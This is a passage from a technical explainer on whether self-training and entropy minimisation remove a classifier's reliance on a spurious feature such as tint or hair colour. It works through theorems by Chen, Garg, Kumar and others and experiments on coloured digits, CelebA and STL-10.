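If the cluster had a high density at zero, log-smoothness would prevent the density from dropping abruptly on either side, so many examples would lie near the boundary and the loss would be high. A low loss therefore implies a low density at zero. The bound on this density shrinks faster than the loss. For bell-shaped clusters, it is a constant times the loss to the power 4/3, so a loss 1,000 times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller.

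Log-concavity then provides the examples that push w2 down. If a single-peaked cluster has very little density at zero, its density must climb steeply towards a peak elsewhere. Log-smoothness prevents the climb from ending too soon, so there must be examples at moderate distances from the boundary, where the loss curves upwards and the tint's spread raises the average loss. Chen and colleagues show that these examples push w2 down more strongly than examples near zero push it up.

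The rest of the proof shows that the assumptions still hold after each step, because the step increases the length of w1, reduces the spread due to x2 and lowers the loss. The pull on w2 toward zero is proportional to w2 itself, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of it, which gives the logarithm in the number of steps.

With a finite sample, the gradient contains random error. The proof uses the gradient along w2 multiplied by w2, which shrinks like the square of w2, so bringing w2 down to ε requires the error in this product to be of order ε². Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed is of order 1/ε⁴. Once w2 is small enough, the error can outweigh the true gradient, which moves w2 toward zero, and w2 then fluctuates below ε instead of reaching zero.

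### Which assumptions are essential

The proof's constants are far stricter than the mechanism requires. For bell-shaped clusters of width 1, the paper's formula for κ gives about 10⁻¹². With two equal clusters, the loss could then be at most about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which would put the cluster centres nearly 29 widths from the boundary. In a direct calculation with a tint spread of 0.5, w2 already starts to fall when the centres are about 1.4 widths away. At 29 widths, every gradient is so small that an ordinary step size would barely change the weights. The theorem proves that the bias can disappear completely under the right structure, but its constants can't be used to predict when this happens in practice.

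A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Chen and colleagues found it hard to tell which of its many technical assumptions were essential. Chen and colleagues replied that the two essential ones were that the signal has structure and that the source classifier is decent, because each rules out one of the known failures.

The calculations support this if "structure" means that few examples lie near the boundary compared with the number at moderate distances, but they don't support treating the exact conditions as requirements. With the clear digits at ±2, the data violate log-smoothness and the tint's spread is three times the suggested limit. Even so, w2 falls by more than half, although the violation keeps it from reaching zero.

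In Theorem 3.1, a "decent" source classifier has a low loss on the target, a large enough signal weight and limited spurious spread. Target accuracy is a condition only in the paper's separate theorem for bell-shaped signals.

### What one could check without target labels

Both the average loss and the density at the boundary can be estimated from the classifier's outputs alone. The density estimate comes from counting the logits near zero. For example, if 1% of them lie within 0.1 of zero, 2f₀ is about 0.1. Comparing the average loss with 2f₀ indicates whether a gradient step would lower w2, provided that x2 is bell-shaped and independent of the signal. In a real network, this comparison is at most a rough warning sign.

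The signal weight and the spurious spread are harder to measure because the user has to know which feature is spurious. Someone who already suspects the tint can measure its spread with the recolouring test described earlier. The algorithm doesn't need this information. Chen and colleagues point out that their result still holds if a rotation mixes the signal and spurious features, since gradient descent treats all directions alike. But when the features are mixed, the user can't tell from the classifier's weights how much of their length belongs to the signal.

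The shape of the clusters is partly testable. *Universal Inference Meets Random Projections* (Dunn, Gangrade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first test of log-concavity that is provably valid for finite samples in any dimension. The test worked best when the data were projected onto many random lines and each line was tested, which resembles the theorem's requirement that every projection be log-concave. However, it tests for a single log-concave density, and a target domain with two well-separated classes is not log-concave, so the user would have to divide the data into clusters first. Splitting them by predicted class would cut the data off at the decision boundary and create a sharp drop in density where the theorem requires smoothness. The test also doesn't measure log-smoothness, and it could easily miss a cluster that makes up 0.1% of the data. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper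 that presented the theorem objected that its image experiments did not show that the distributional assumptions held.

Both the classifier's accuracy on the target and whether the tint is independent of the class there depend on the target labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the source distribution and the unlabelled target inputs does not determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy. Determining it also requires assumptions about the shift that leave only one possible relation between inputs and labels.

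They propose an estimate of target accuracy that works under some such assumptions. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals source accuracy, then takes the share of target examples above the same threshold as the estimate. In a two-feature model much like the coloured digits, this correctly tracks target accuracy as the spurious correlation weakens. It requires the signal to keep the same distribution within each class, and it overestimates accuracy if the clearest examples disappear from the target. On real images, the average error ranged from 0.8 percentage points for newly collected photographs of familiar kinds of object to about 18 points for one benchmark with unfamiliar subtypes. Such an estimate can support the assumption that the source classifier is decent, but cannot prove it.

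### What the theorem leaves open

Another reviewer noted that Theorem 3.1 does not bound the accuracy of the final classifier. The proof never uses the target labels. It shows that w2 goes to zero, and that w1 settles near a local minimum of the loss among classifiers without the spurious feature if the updates include a little random noise. If the target handwriting fell into two clearly separated groups, upright and slanted, a classifier could stop using colour and divide the digits by slant, with low entropy and 50% accuracy. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that such a minimum can have poor accuracy, and said that ruling it out would need stronger assumptions about the data.

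*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) does bound final accuracy, but under stricter conditions. The data form two perfectly round clusters, one per class, each densest at its centre. If the starting error is below a fixed constant, self-training brings the classifier within any chosen distance of the best possible accuracy. A spurious feature fits this model only if its spread equals that of the noise in every other direction. For bell-shaped clusters and the exponential loss, the proof allows a starting error of at most about 0.16%, so this guarantee is also much narrower than its general form suggests. The algorithm divides the logits by a temperature at least as large as the distance from zero to each cluster's centre. This keeps the classifier from becoming so confident on typical examples that they lose their influence,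 as happens to the clear digits at ±10.

Chen and colleagues also assume that the spurious correlation vanishes in the target. If some of it remains, using the feature can still lower entropy. Suppose the signal scores are ±2 and the tint still matches the class in 58% of target images. Then w2 settles at about 0.07 instead of zero, because the tint moves slightly more logits away from the boundary than towards it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a related setting, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and the correlation may persist in the unlabelled data.

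The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, because it assumes that x1 and x2 are fixed measurements and that adaptation changes only their weights. In a deep network, adaptation can also change the internal features, so a spurious feature that starts as a bell curve may not remain one, and a minority that starts at the boundary may move away from it.

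## How accurate must the source classifier be for self-training to remove the bias?

The source classifier needs a different accuracy in different target domains for self-training to repair it rather than make it worse. Accuracy barely above 50% is enough in some domains, while 90% is too low in others. Of two theorems about linear classifiers, one requires a minimum accuracy and the other compares the size of the signal with the spread of the spurious feature.

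### A guarantee that starts above 99%

Chen and colleagues prove a second result, Theorem 3.2, for a signal feature that follows a bell curve within each class. Its mean is γ for high digits and −γ for low ones, and its standard deviation is σ1. The spurious feature has standard deviation σ2 in the target, and the weights have a fixed length R. Self-training then drives w2 to zero and reaches the best possible target accuracy, provided that the source classifier's error on the target is at most

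ρ = Φ(−r(Rσ_max) / (Rσ_min))

Here σ_max and σ_min are the larger and the smaller of the two standard deviations, and r is the function

r(s) = s² + s·√(2 ln(3.19/s)) for s up to 3.19, and 2s² for larger s

The proof converts the accuracy requirement into a minimum distance between the mean logit and the decision boundary. A high digit's logit has mean w1γ and standard deviation s, so the classifier is right with probability Φ(w1γ/s). Since s is at least Rσ_min, an error of at most ρ requires w1γ to be at least r(Rσ_max). At that distance, increasing s raises the average loss, whatever its current value. A gradient step therefore shrinks w2. It also lengthens w1, so the lower bound on w1γ still holds at the next step.

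If the two standard deviations are equal, the bound depends only on their common value times R. The required accuracy is 99.7% when that product is 0.1, 99.4% when it is 1 and 99.8% when it is 2. The lowest required accuracy is about 99.2%, when the product is about 0.5. If one standard deviation is twice the other, the theorem allows at best about six errors in ten million images. The theorem allows no errors if the signal has no noise, as with the equally clear digits in the three domains above.

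These figures are sufficient for success but far from necessary. At a spread of 1, the theorem requires a mean logit of 2.52, but the exact formula shows that extra spread raises the loss once the mean logit is above about 1.3, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. Even 90% is higher than necessary, because colour's share of the weight can fall while the gradient is still raising w2.

With equal standard deviations, unlimited data and small steps, a classifier needs only a positive weight on shape to end up using shape alone, even if its initial target accuracy is 51%. Because the weights have a fixed length, the logits have the same spread however that length is divided between shape and colour. The loss can then fall only if the mean logit moves away from zero, which means raising w1, the weight on shape. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier also improved from 82% accuracy,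 well below the level the theorem requires.

### A source classifier that prefers the spurious feature

Theorem 3.2 takes the source classifier as given. In their 2023 paper on contrastive learning and self-training, Garg and colleagues derive the classifier from the source data, using the model from the simulation described earlier.

In their source domain, the signal is exactly γ for one class and −γ for the other along one direction, with noise only in directions that carry no information about the label. There are also d spurious coordinates, each equal to +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Together they separate the classes by √d on either side of zero, because d coordinates of size 1 add up to a vector of length √d. If w1 is the weight along the signal direction and w2 the weight along the combined spurious direction, every source example has a logit of size

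w1·γ + w2·√d

on the correct side. Training on the labelled data makes this sum large. For weights of a given length, the sum is largest when w1 and w2 are in the ratio γ to √d. The classifier therefore uses both features, each in proportion to how widely it separates the classes in the source. This is why the spurious weight in their simulation was about nine times the signal weight. A feature can be weak in each coordinate and still dominate by appearing in many of them, as a photograph's background does.

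In the target, the spurious coordinates become independent noise with standard deviation σ, and the source classifier's accuracy is

Φ(γ² / (σ√d))

The simulation used γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and d = 20, which gives the 52% reported earlier. Garg and colleagues point out that such a classifier violates an assumption of the earlier analysis by Chen and colleagues, which starts with a classifier that relies only a little on the spurious feature. Ordinary training doesn't produce a classifier like that when the source correlation is perfect and spread over many coordinates.

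Their Theorem 2 describes what self-training does from this starting point, given unlimited unlabelled data. In its formal version, it has two parts:

- If σ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 1/(2√σ), the classifier ends up using only the spurious feature, with 50% target accuracy.
- If γ ≥ σ, it ends up using only the signal, with 100% target accuracy.

The paper's main text shortens the first condition to "γ < 1/2σ", which could mean half of σ or 1/(2σ). At σ = 1, both readings put the boundary at 0.5, where the running example lies. The formal version includes the boundary, so it covers the example.

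The formal failure condition behaves strangely as σ grows. At σ = 4, it guarantees failure only for γ up to 0.25, although a more widely spread spurious feature should make failure easier. Garg and colleagues say their simplifications made the condition loose. They also call it "necessary", but the proof shows that it is sufficient, because failure is certain for any γ in the range it gives. The proof does not establish what happens between that range and γ = σ.

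### Why the outcome switches abruptly

The formula for the average loss, g(m, s), settles most of the open range. In this model, m = w1γ is the signal's contribution to the logit and s = w2σ is the spread from the spurious feature. Define

A = −(1/m) · ∂g/∂m and B = −(1/s) · ∂g/∂s

A measures how much the loss gains from moving the logits' centre away from zero, and B how much it gains from spreading them out. One gradient step of size η then multiplies w1 by 1 + ηγ²A and w2 by 1 + ησ²B. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of the weights, so reliance on the spurious feature grows exactly when

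σ²B > γ²A

B is never larger than A, because the surrogate loss is a mixture of bell curves of different widths and the inequality holds for each of them. So if γ is at least σ, the weight on the signal grows relative to the weight on the spurious feature at every step, whenever w1 starts above zero. The second half of Theorem 2 needs no minimum accuracy. With γ = σ = 1 and a million spurious coordinates, the source classifier classifies 50.04% of target images correctly, and self-training still raises its accuracy to 100%.

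If γ is smaller than σ, the outcome depends on where the classifier starts. When it relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, m is close to zero and A and B are nearly equal, so self-training favours the feature with the larger scale. As the signal's contribution grows, B falls relative to A and eventually becomes negative, which favours the signal. Between these extremes is an unstable balance point. If the signal's contribution starts below this point, the feedback loop described earlier brings B closer to A, so each step towards the spurious feature strengthens the next, while above it the same loop favours the signal.

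The next table gives the balance point as a target accuracy for σ = 1 and d = 20. These values hold for the surrogate loss with weights of length 1, unlimited data and small steps.

| γ | Accuracy after source training | Accuracy needed for success | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.98 | 58.5% | 60% | 50% |
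| 0.99 | 58.7% | 57% | 100% |
| 1 | 58.8% | anything above 50% | 100% |

Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 changes the source classifier's accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points and the final accuracy by 50. Garg and colleagues saw the same kind of jump in their simulations as they increased γ relative to σ, while the source classifier's accuracy rose gradually. In practice the jump would be less sharp, because the two growth rates nearly cancel close to the balance point, and a run can need a thousand or more steps of size 0.1 before its direction becomes clear.

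Adding more spurious coordinates moves the source classifier closer to total reliance on them, and moves the switch between failure and success closer to γ = σ. Failure therefore extends well beyond the range where the theorem guarantees it. At σ = 4, any γ below 4 leads to failure if the source classifier has enough spurious coordinates.

The same calculation covers the noisy signal of Theorem 3.2. Noise with standard deviation σ1 changes the factor for w1 to 1 + η(γ²A + σ1²B). If

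γ² + σ1² ≥ σ2²

the signal again gains at every step from any start with positive signal weight. The left-hand side is the total variance of the signal feature over the whole target domain, both classes together, and the right-hand side is the variance of the spurious feature. Equal standard deviations always meet the condition, which is why 51% was enough there. Oymak and Gulcu's analysis of a single step, described earlier, led to the same comparison of variances.

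The required accuracy therefore depends on the features as much as on the classifier. Measuring shape in a different unit, as in the earlier example, can make a domain that failed the condition satisfy it. Contrastive pretraining, in which a network first learns its features from unlabelled data, can help self-training in the same way.

The variance rule relies on each class forming a single bell curve. In the earlier example, 90% of the digits were very clear and 10% were smudged. The clear digits gave shape an enormous variance, which easily met the rule's condition, yet adaptation still raised colour's share of the weight. The rule is also less reliable when data is limited, because the pseudo-labels from a classifier with 50.04% accuracy contain so little signal that sampling error could easily push it the wrong way.

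### When the wrong labels are random

Other theoretical work on self-training differs mainly in what it assumes about wrong pseudo-labels. The oldest approach treats them as random. Chen and colleagues note that co-training, a classical method in which classifiers trained on two separate sets of features label examples for each other, assumes that these mistakes don't depend on the input, so the problem reduces to learning from noisy labels.

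Random label errors do little harm to a linear classifier. If 20% of labels flip at random, the average product of label and features shrinks to 60% of its size but keeps its direction, so with enough data the classifier learns the same relative weights. Pseudo-labels that are 80% correct do more harm when the errors come from the classifier's reliance on tint. These errors occur on the digits with misleading tints, so the pseudo-labels correlate with tint even though the true classes do not, and more data does not remove this correlation.

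*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) analyses retraining on noisy labels when the data come from two spherical Gaussian clusters. Its model has only one domain and no feature whose relation to the label changes, so it doesn't show how accurate the source classifier must be to remove reliance on a spurious feature.

### When the shift is gradual

Kumar and colleagues allow wrong labels of any kind but limit how many there can be. In their gradual version of self-training, each classifier labels the next domain's data, and a new classifier trains on those labels. Suppose that no example moves further than ρ between neighbouring domains and that the classifier's weights have length at most R. The quantity 1/R is then the margin, the distance that the classifier tries to keep between the examples and its boundary. If ρ is smaller than the margin, one round of self-training gives

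new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could achieve in the new domain. The loss here is the ramp loss, which lies between 0 and 1 and is never lower than the error rate. An example that the old classifier labelled correctly with a full margin can't cross the boundary in one small shift, so most new pseudo-labels are right. The proof doesn't care which examples make up the rest.

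The bound limits how much the loss can grow but doesn't show that self-training removes any bias. If each shift is a tenth of the margin and the source loss is 1%, then with unlimited data the bound on the loss is about 24% after three domains. After five it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss doubles with every second domain until it reaches 50%, so the exponential growth is not just an artefact of the proof.

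Whether a fading spurious correlation counts as gradual depends on how it fades. If the tints gradually lose strength, each image moves a short distance and the theory applies. If a growing share of images switches to the opposite tint, each of those images moves the whole distance between the two colours, so the theory does not apply even when few images switch at a time. Kumar and colleagues tested the second kind of change with rotation in place of colour. In each successive domain, they replaced a few more upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, about the same as the 33.0% from adapting directly to the final domain. The accuracy reported earlier for a gradually increasing angle was 88%.

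They obtain a stronger result when each class has an isotropic Gaussian distribution. If the source classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is within 1/4 of the best weight vector for the source, and the class means move slowly enough, self-training produces the best classifier for the target. The proof assumes unlimited data and an optimizer that finds the lowest loss near the previous weights.

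This result covers the removal of a spurious feature. Suppose the high digits have a mean of 1 in shape and 2 in colour in the source, the low digits have the opposite values, and every direction has a standard deviation of 1. The best source classifier puts twice as much weight on colour as on shape. If the colour mean then fades to zero over eight equal steps, the theorem guarantees that the final classifier uses only shape. Its target accuracy is 84%, compared with 67% for the source classifier. The guarantee depends on how close the initial classifier is to the best one for the source, where colour is still useful, and not on how accurate it is in the final target.

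By the variance rule, adapting directly to the target in small steps would also work in this example. Intermediate domains are needed when the source classifier gets most of the target wrong. Kumar and colleagues show that even when every domain is perfectly separable, a classifier with no errors in the source can be wrong on every example two domains later. Self-training directly on that domain then leaves it wrong on every example.

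### When correct neighbours can outvote wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives conditions under which self-training corrects wrong labels in deep networks. Two inputs count as neighbours if a small perturbation or an augmentation, such as a slightly different crop, connects them. The central assumption is expansion, which means that within each class, the neighbours of any small enough set of inputs have at least c times the set's probability, for some c greater than 1. In Amini and colleagues' summary, the classes must also be well separated in terms of these neighbours.

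Under the expansion assumption, a small set of mislabelled images has many correctly labelled neighbours. Consistency regularization penalizes the network for giving neighbours different labels, so the correct labels can spread into the mislabelled set. This can correct biased mistakes, but only if they are few enough and do not form an isolated group.

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends this approach to tasks where some errors cost more than others. Its theorem requires an expansion factor above 3 for sets whose size is determined by the sum of the pseudo-labeller's and the ideal classifier's weighted errors. A set can't triple if it already holds more than a third of the total, so the two errors must sum to less than one third. This is a much weaker requirement than 99.2% accuracy, but the theorem also relies on the assumption about neighbours.

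A spurious feature can break that assumption. Suppose the digits in the target domain are printed in two distinct inks, and the augmentations shift and crop the digits but never change the ink. The digits in the misleading ink have no neighbours in the other ink, so they form a closed set with an expansion factor of 1, and a classifier that uses only ink incurs no consistency penalty. Augmentations that recoloured the digits would connect the two groups, but choosing them requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature.

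Garg and colleagues also object that expansion theory describes the classifier that minimizes the training objective, not the steps by which self-training reaches it. If the helpful augmentations are rare, correct labels may spread too slowly to matter in a finite run. They therefore analyze how the weights change step by step, as Chen and colleagues did.

*Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (2021) tries to detect wrong pseudo-labels by using the labelled source data as a check. In a forward step, the source classifier labels the target data. A reverse step then favours pseudo-labels that can train a model to classify the source data well. The reasoning is that a model trained on wrong target labels will classify the source data poorly.

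Inaccurate pseudo-labels can pass the reverse test when there is a spurious feature. In Garg and colleagues' model, pseudo-labels based on the spurious coordinates are right for only half of the target. But a classifier trained on them learns to use those coordinates, which always match the label in the source, so it scores 100% on the reverse test, the same as a classifier that uses only the signal.

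## What happens in experiments where the spurious feature is planted on purpose?

To test whether the results for linear classifiers also hold for neural networks, researchers plant a spurious feature that matches the label in the labelled images but not in the unlabelled ones. They hide the true labels of the unlabelled images from the algorithm, then use them to check whether accuracy rose or fell.

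### Coloured digits

Chen and colleagues ran their main test on all ten digits. As in the two-class version, they split each image's brightness between two colour channels, in the proportions c and 1 − c. For each source image, with probability p, they drew c from a band reserved for its digit: 0 to 0.1 for a 0, 0.1 to 0.2 for a 1, and so on. For the remaining source images and all target images, they drew c at random between 0 and 1.

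They divided the images into 20,000 for source training, 10,000 for source testing, 30,000 for adaptation and 10,000 for target testing. The classifier was a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They trained it on the source until it converged, then minimized entropy on the target images. They updated the weights once per pass through those images.

| Task | Strength of the planted correlation (p) | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
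|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | 0.95 | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits | 0.97 | 72% | 67% |
| Two classes of digit | 0.80 | 94% | 96% |

Raising p from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces the number of misleadingly coloured digits in the source training set from about 900 to about 540, given that a random colour falls in the wrong band nine times out of ten. These are the images that teach the network to use shape, and their loss is hard to detect from source accuracy. At p = 0.97, the network scored 98% on source test images, but a classifier that used only the colour band would have scored 97.3% there and 10% in the target.

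The two ten-digit runs also differ in length. Chen and colleagues adapted for 300 passes at p = 0.95 but only 50 at p = 0.97, so the second network lost five points in a sixth of the training. They conclude that self-training needs a decently accurate source classifier in practice as well as in theory. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because raising p lowered the starting accuracy and presumably also increased the reliance on colour. Either change could have turned the improvement into a loss, and two starting points aren't enough to locate a threshold.

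Accuracy is also only indirect evidence of reliance on colour. A network might lose five points because it follows colour more closely, confuses similar shapes more often, or stops predicting one of the digits. Chen and colleagues checked reliance directly for the two-class digits, where adaptation helped, by recolouring fixed images. For the ten-digit task, where adaptation failed, they report only accuracy. Growing reliance on colour is the most likely explanation for that failure, but they did not measure it.

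Adaptation introduces some errors even when it improves accuracy overall. In the two-class task, it corrected the predictions for 349 of the 10,000 test images but misclassified 86 that the source classifier had got right. The source classifier had got some of those 86 right only because of their tint. After adaptation, the network relied less on tint and misclassified them based on their shape.

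### Hair colour as a shortcut for gender

Chen and colleagues also planted a correlation in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with attributes such as hair colour. They trained a model to predict gender from labelled source images of 1,250 blond men and 1,749 non-blond women, so the model could have classified every image correctly by hair colour alone. The target set was 57,000 unlabelled photographs with CelebA's natural mix of hair colour and gender.

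A convolutional network trained on the source images reached 94% accuracy on the source and 81% on the target. Chen and colleagues then trained it to minimize the usual loss on the labelled source images plus the entropy of its predictions on the target images. Target accuracy rose to 88%. In a random sample of the photographs that the network newly classified correctly, most showed blond women, non-blond men, or people with hats or unusual hairstyles, which suggests that the network now relied less on hair.

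In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) planted the opposite correlation and got a mixed result. Their labelled set had 500 blond women and 500 non-blond men. For the unlabelled set, they chose 1,000 photographs of each combination of hair colour and gender, so the two attributes were independent.

The experiments compared four networks that differ in the image information they can use. The standard network, a VGG16, receives the full image. BagNet also receives the full image but computes its features from small patches, 20 pixels wide in a 96-pixel image, so it tends to use texture and colour rather than overall shape. The other two networks receive only the output of an edge detector (Canny or Sobel), which suppresses most of the colour.

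Jain and colleagues ran self-training for 20 rounds, training the same network further in each round and keeping the labelled images in use. They began with the most confident 5% of the pseudo-labels, balanced by class, and added another 5% per round until they had used the whole unlabelled set.

| Network | Accuracy with labelled data only | After self-training on balanced data | After self-training on data that share the correlation |
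|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.1% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| BagNet | 69.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Canny edges | 80.9% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Sobel edges | 82.9% | 85.4% | not reported |

(The 95% confidence intervals are about half a point on either side.)

On the balanced data, only BagNet got worse. It started slightly ahead of the standard network but lost 4.5 points, while the standard network gained 4.5. So starting accuracy didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall, just as it didn't in the linear model. A plausible explanation, which Jain and colleagues didn't test, is that the standard network can use the shape of a face when hair is misleading, whereas BagNet processes too little of the face at once to do so.

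They do give some evidence about where the errors fall. At the end of self-training, they took each network's final pseudo-labels and trained a new standard network on them from scratch. The accuracy of these new networks varied greatly by group:

| Network that supplied the pseudo-labels | Blond women | Non-blond men | Non-blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.8% | 95.9% | 47.1% | 55.6% |
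| BagNet | 97.3% | 96.3% | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| Canny edges | 94.4% | 96.2% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| Sobel edges | 96.0% | 96.6% | 73.4% | 70.6% |

A classifier that used only hair colour would score 100% on the first two groups and 0% on the others. The network trained on BagNet's pseudo-labels came closest to this pattern.

Jain and colleagues don't report the same breakdown before self-training, but BagNet's overall accuracy of 69.4% gives a lower bound. Blond women and non-blond men make up half of the test set. Even if BagNet classified all of them correctly, it must have been right on at least 38% of the other half, the blond men and non-blond women. The new network trained on its pseudo-labels was right on about 36% of those images. This points to a stronger hair-colour bias rather than a general loss of skill, though it compares two different kinds of network.

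By the same rough calculation, the standard network started at about 38% on the images that contradict the correlation, if it already scored about 96% on those that fit it. Its successor reached 47%, so reliance on hair probably fell but was still heavy.

### A tint that self-training barely touches

In their other experiment, Jain and colleagues used STL-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. They added a different colour to each class in the 1,000 labelled images and left the unlabelled and test images unaltered.

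| Network | Before self-training | After self-training | Without the tint, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.0% | 17.6% | 53.7% and 59.9% |
| BagNet | 13.1% | 13.5% | 52.0% and 57.8% |
| Canny edges | 56.0% | 57.3% | 56.3% and 58.4% |

The tint lowered the standard network's accuracy by about 40 points, and self-training recovered fewer than four of them. The Canny network lost almost no accuracy, because edge detection removes most of the tint. This experiment doesn't show self-training making a bias worse, but a network at 13% accuracy can't fall much further, and it could come to rely more on colour without any visible change in accuracy.

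The STL-10 target also differs from the one in the theory. The planted tint is random in the coloured-digit target but absent from the STL-10 target, so the network applies what it learned about tint to natural colours, such as a blue sky. Those colours may be related to the class, but not in the way the network learned. Self-training then starts from pseudo-labels that are mostly wrong, and very few images can correct them.

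### When the unlabelled data share the correlation

In a further test, shown in the last column of the CelebA table, Jain and colleagues replaced the balanced unlabelled images with 2,000 of blond women and 2,000 of non-blond men. Every image in this new set fits the hair-colour rule.

This change removed BagNet's loss and the Canny network's gain. A network that relies on hair colour gives almost all of the skewed images the correct label, so self-training mostly gives it more examples of what it has already learned. On balanced data, the same network labels many blond men as women. Jain and colleagues argue that training on these wrong labels suppresses every feature other than hair. The Canny network detects hair colour poorly and labels most of the same images correctly, so it benefits from images that break the link between hair colour and gender.

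Collecting unlabelled data that break the correlation is therefore not enough to make self-training safe. Removing the bias requires such data, because without them a hair-colour rule and a facial-feature rule make the same predictions. But if the network already follows the spurious feature closely, it mislabels these images.

The standard network doesn't fit this account well. Its accuracy rose 4.5 points after self-training on the balanced data and 6.3 points after self-training on the skewed data. Jain and colleagues write that self-training on the skewed data did not significantly change the accuracy of the standard network or BagNet, and that both performed worse after self-training on the balanced data. Their main results match these statements for BagNet but not for the standard network. However, the standard network's advantage from skewed data reversed when they trained a new network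 on its final pseudo-labels. The new network's accuracy was 69.1% with the skewed data and 71.9% with the balanced data.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* shows a similar effect when a strong student network learns from a weaker teacher's labels. Its experiments cover four image datasets with planted or naturally skewed correlations, including Waterbirds, in which images that contradict the correlation make up 0% to 5% of the original training data. The networks are pretrained, and only their final layer is trained further.

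When the teacher had learned from the skewed data, the student outperformed it most reliably if the unlabelled data were equally skewed. The student's average advantage in both average and worst-group accuracy shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's advantage grew with more images that contradicted the correlation. A shrinking advantage doesn't mean that the student became more biased than its teacher, so this is weaker evidence of harm than BagNet's fall, but it supports the view that the value of balanced data depends on the quality of the labels assigned to them.

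### Why the two CelebA experiments disagree

The starting networks account for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' network improved from 81% to 88% target accuracy. Jain and colleagues' two edge-based networks began at 81% and 83% and also improved, to between 85% and 86%, so the two studies agree for networks with similar starting accuracy. BagNet, the only network that got worse, began at 69%. But the standard network began at 67% and improved, so low starting accuracy alone doesn't explain BagNet's failure.

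Both studies kept using the labelled source data during adaptation, so that data can't explain the difference between their results. Keeping it may not help anyway. It stops the network from forgetting the task, but in both studies it also continues to reward the hair-colour rule, which is right on every labelled image. In *Make the U in UDA Matter*, Yue, Zhang and Sun (2023) argue that adaptation methods often fail for this reason. They say the source labels dominate training and the target images serve only as auxiliary data, so the method ignores structure in the target data that could reveal the correlation as spurious. Neither CelebA study compares adaptation with and without the labelled loss.

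Selecting examples by confidence may matter more. Chen and colleagues applied the entropy loss to the target images without a confidence filter, while Jain and colleagues added the most confident predictions first. For a network that uses both hair and face, those are likely to be blond women and non-blond men, because their hair and face point to the same class. The early rounds would then strengthen the planted correlation before the network had trained on many exceptions. By the time it labelled the exceptions in later rounds, it would have had thousands more updates that favoured hair. This fits BagNet's result, but the standard network improved under the same selection, and neither study isolates the effect.

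The target data also differed. Chen and colleagues had 57,000 unlabelled photographs, compared with 4,000 in the balanced set, and hair colour was correlated with gender in them. The mix can be estimated from CelebA's standard test set, which Jain and colleagues report is 12.4% blond women, 48.9% non-blond women, 0.9% blond men and 37.8% non-blond men. In the source data that Chen and colleagues built, blond hair meant a man and non-blond hair meant a woman. In a target with the test set's proportions, the first rule is wrong for about 93% of blond people and the second is right for about 56% of the rest. In the balanced set, both rules are right half the time.

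The CelebA experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't satisfy the independence assumption in their theorem. The many blond women might have made the hair rule easier to unlearn, but the slight majority of women among non-blond people would have had the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the proportions alone which effect was larger. The experiment shows that adaptation can help a real network with a planted bias, but it is less useful as a test of the theorem.

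### Harsher tests and natural shifts

More recently, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested targets in which the spurious feature is reversed instead of random. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, they divided Waterbirds, CelebA and a coloured version of MNIST each into four groups by class and spurious attribute, then used the smallest group as the target and the other three as the source. Every target image therefore belongs to the same class and has an attribute associated with the wrong class. The table shows target accuracy for two existing methods, ATDOC and STAR, which Kim and colleagues describe as pseudo-labelling methods.

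| Dataset | Unlabelled target images | Source classifier | ATDOC | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 48.4% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 35.5% | 31.8% | 24.4% |
| Coloured MNIST | 2,998 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |

ATDOC and STAR both work well on ordinary shifts between digit datasets. With 100 unlabelled images per class, ATDOC raised accuracy from 59.6% to 83.3% when adapting from photographed house numbers to MNIST. On CelebA with the spurious correlation, both did worse than the source classifier, and STAR lost 11 points. Kim and colleagues attribute such failures to inaccurate pseudo-labels that spread errors during training.

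The Waterbirds result is harder to interpret because 56 target images may be too few for any method. A lack of data is a less convincing explanation for coloured MNIST, where the source classifier was wrong on 99% of the target images, so almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong. All three targets are also harsher than the one in the theory, where a spurious feature helps as often as it misleads. They show how badly adaptation can do when the correlation reverses, but they don't reproduce the result at p = 0.97, where the colour was random and the source classifier was still right on most images.

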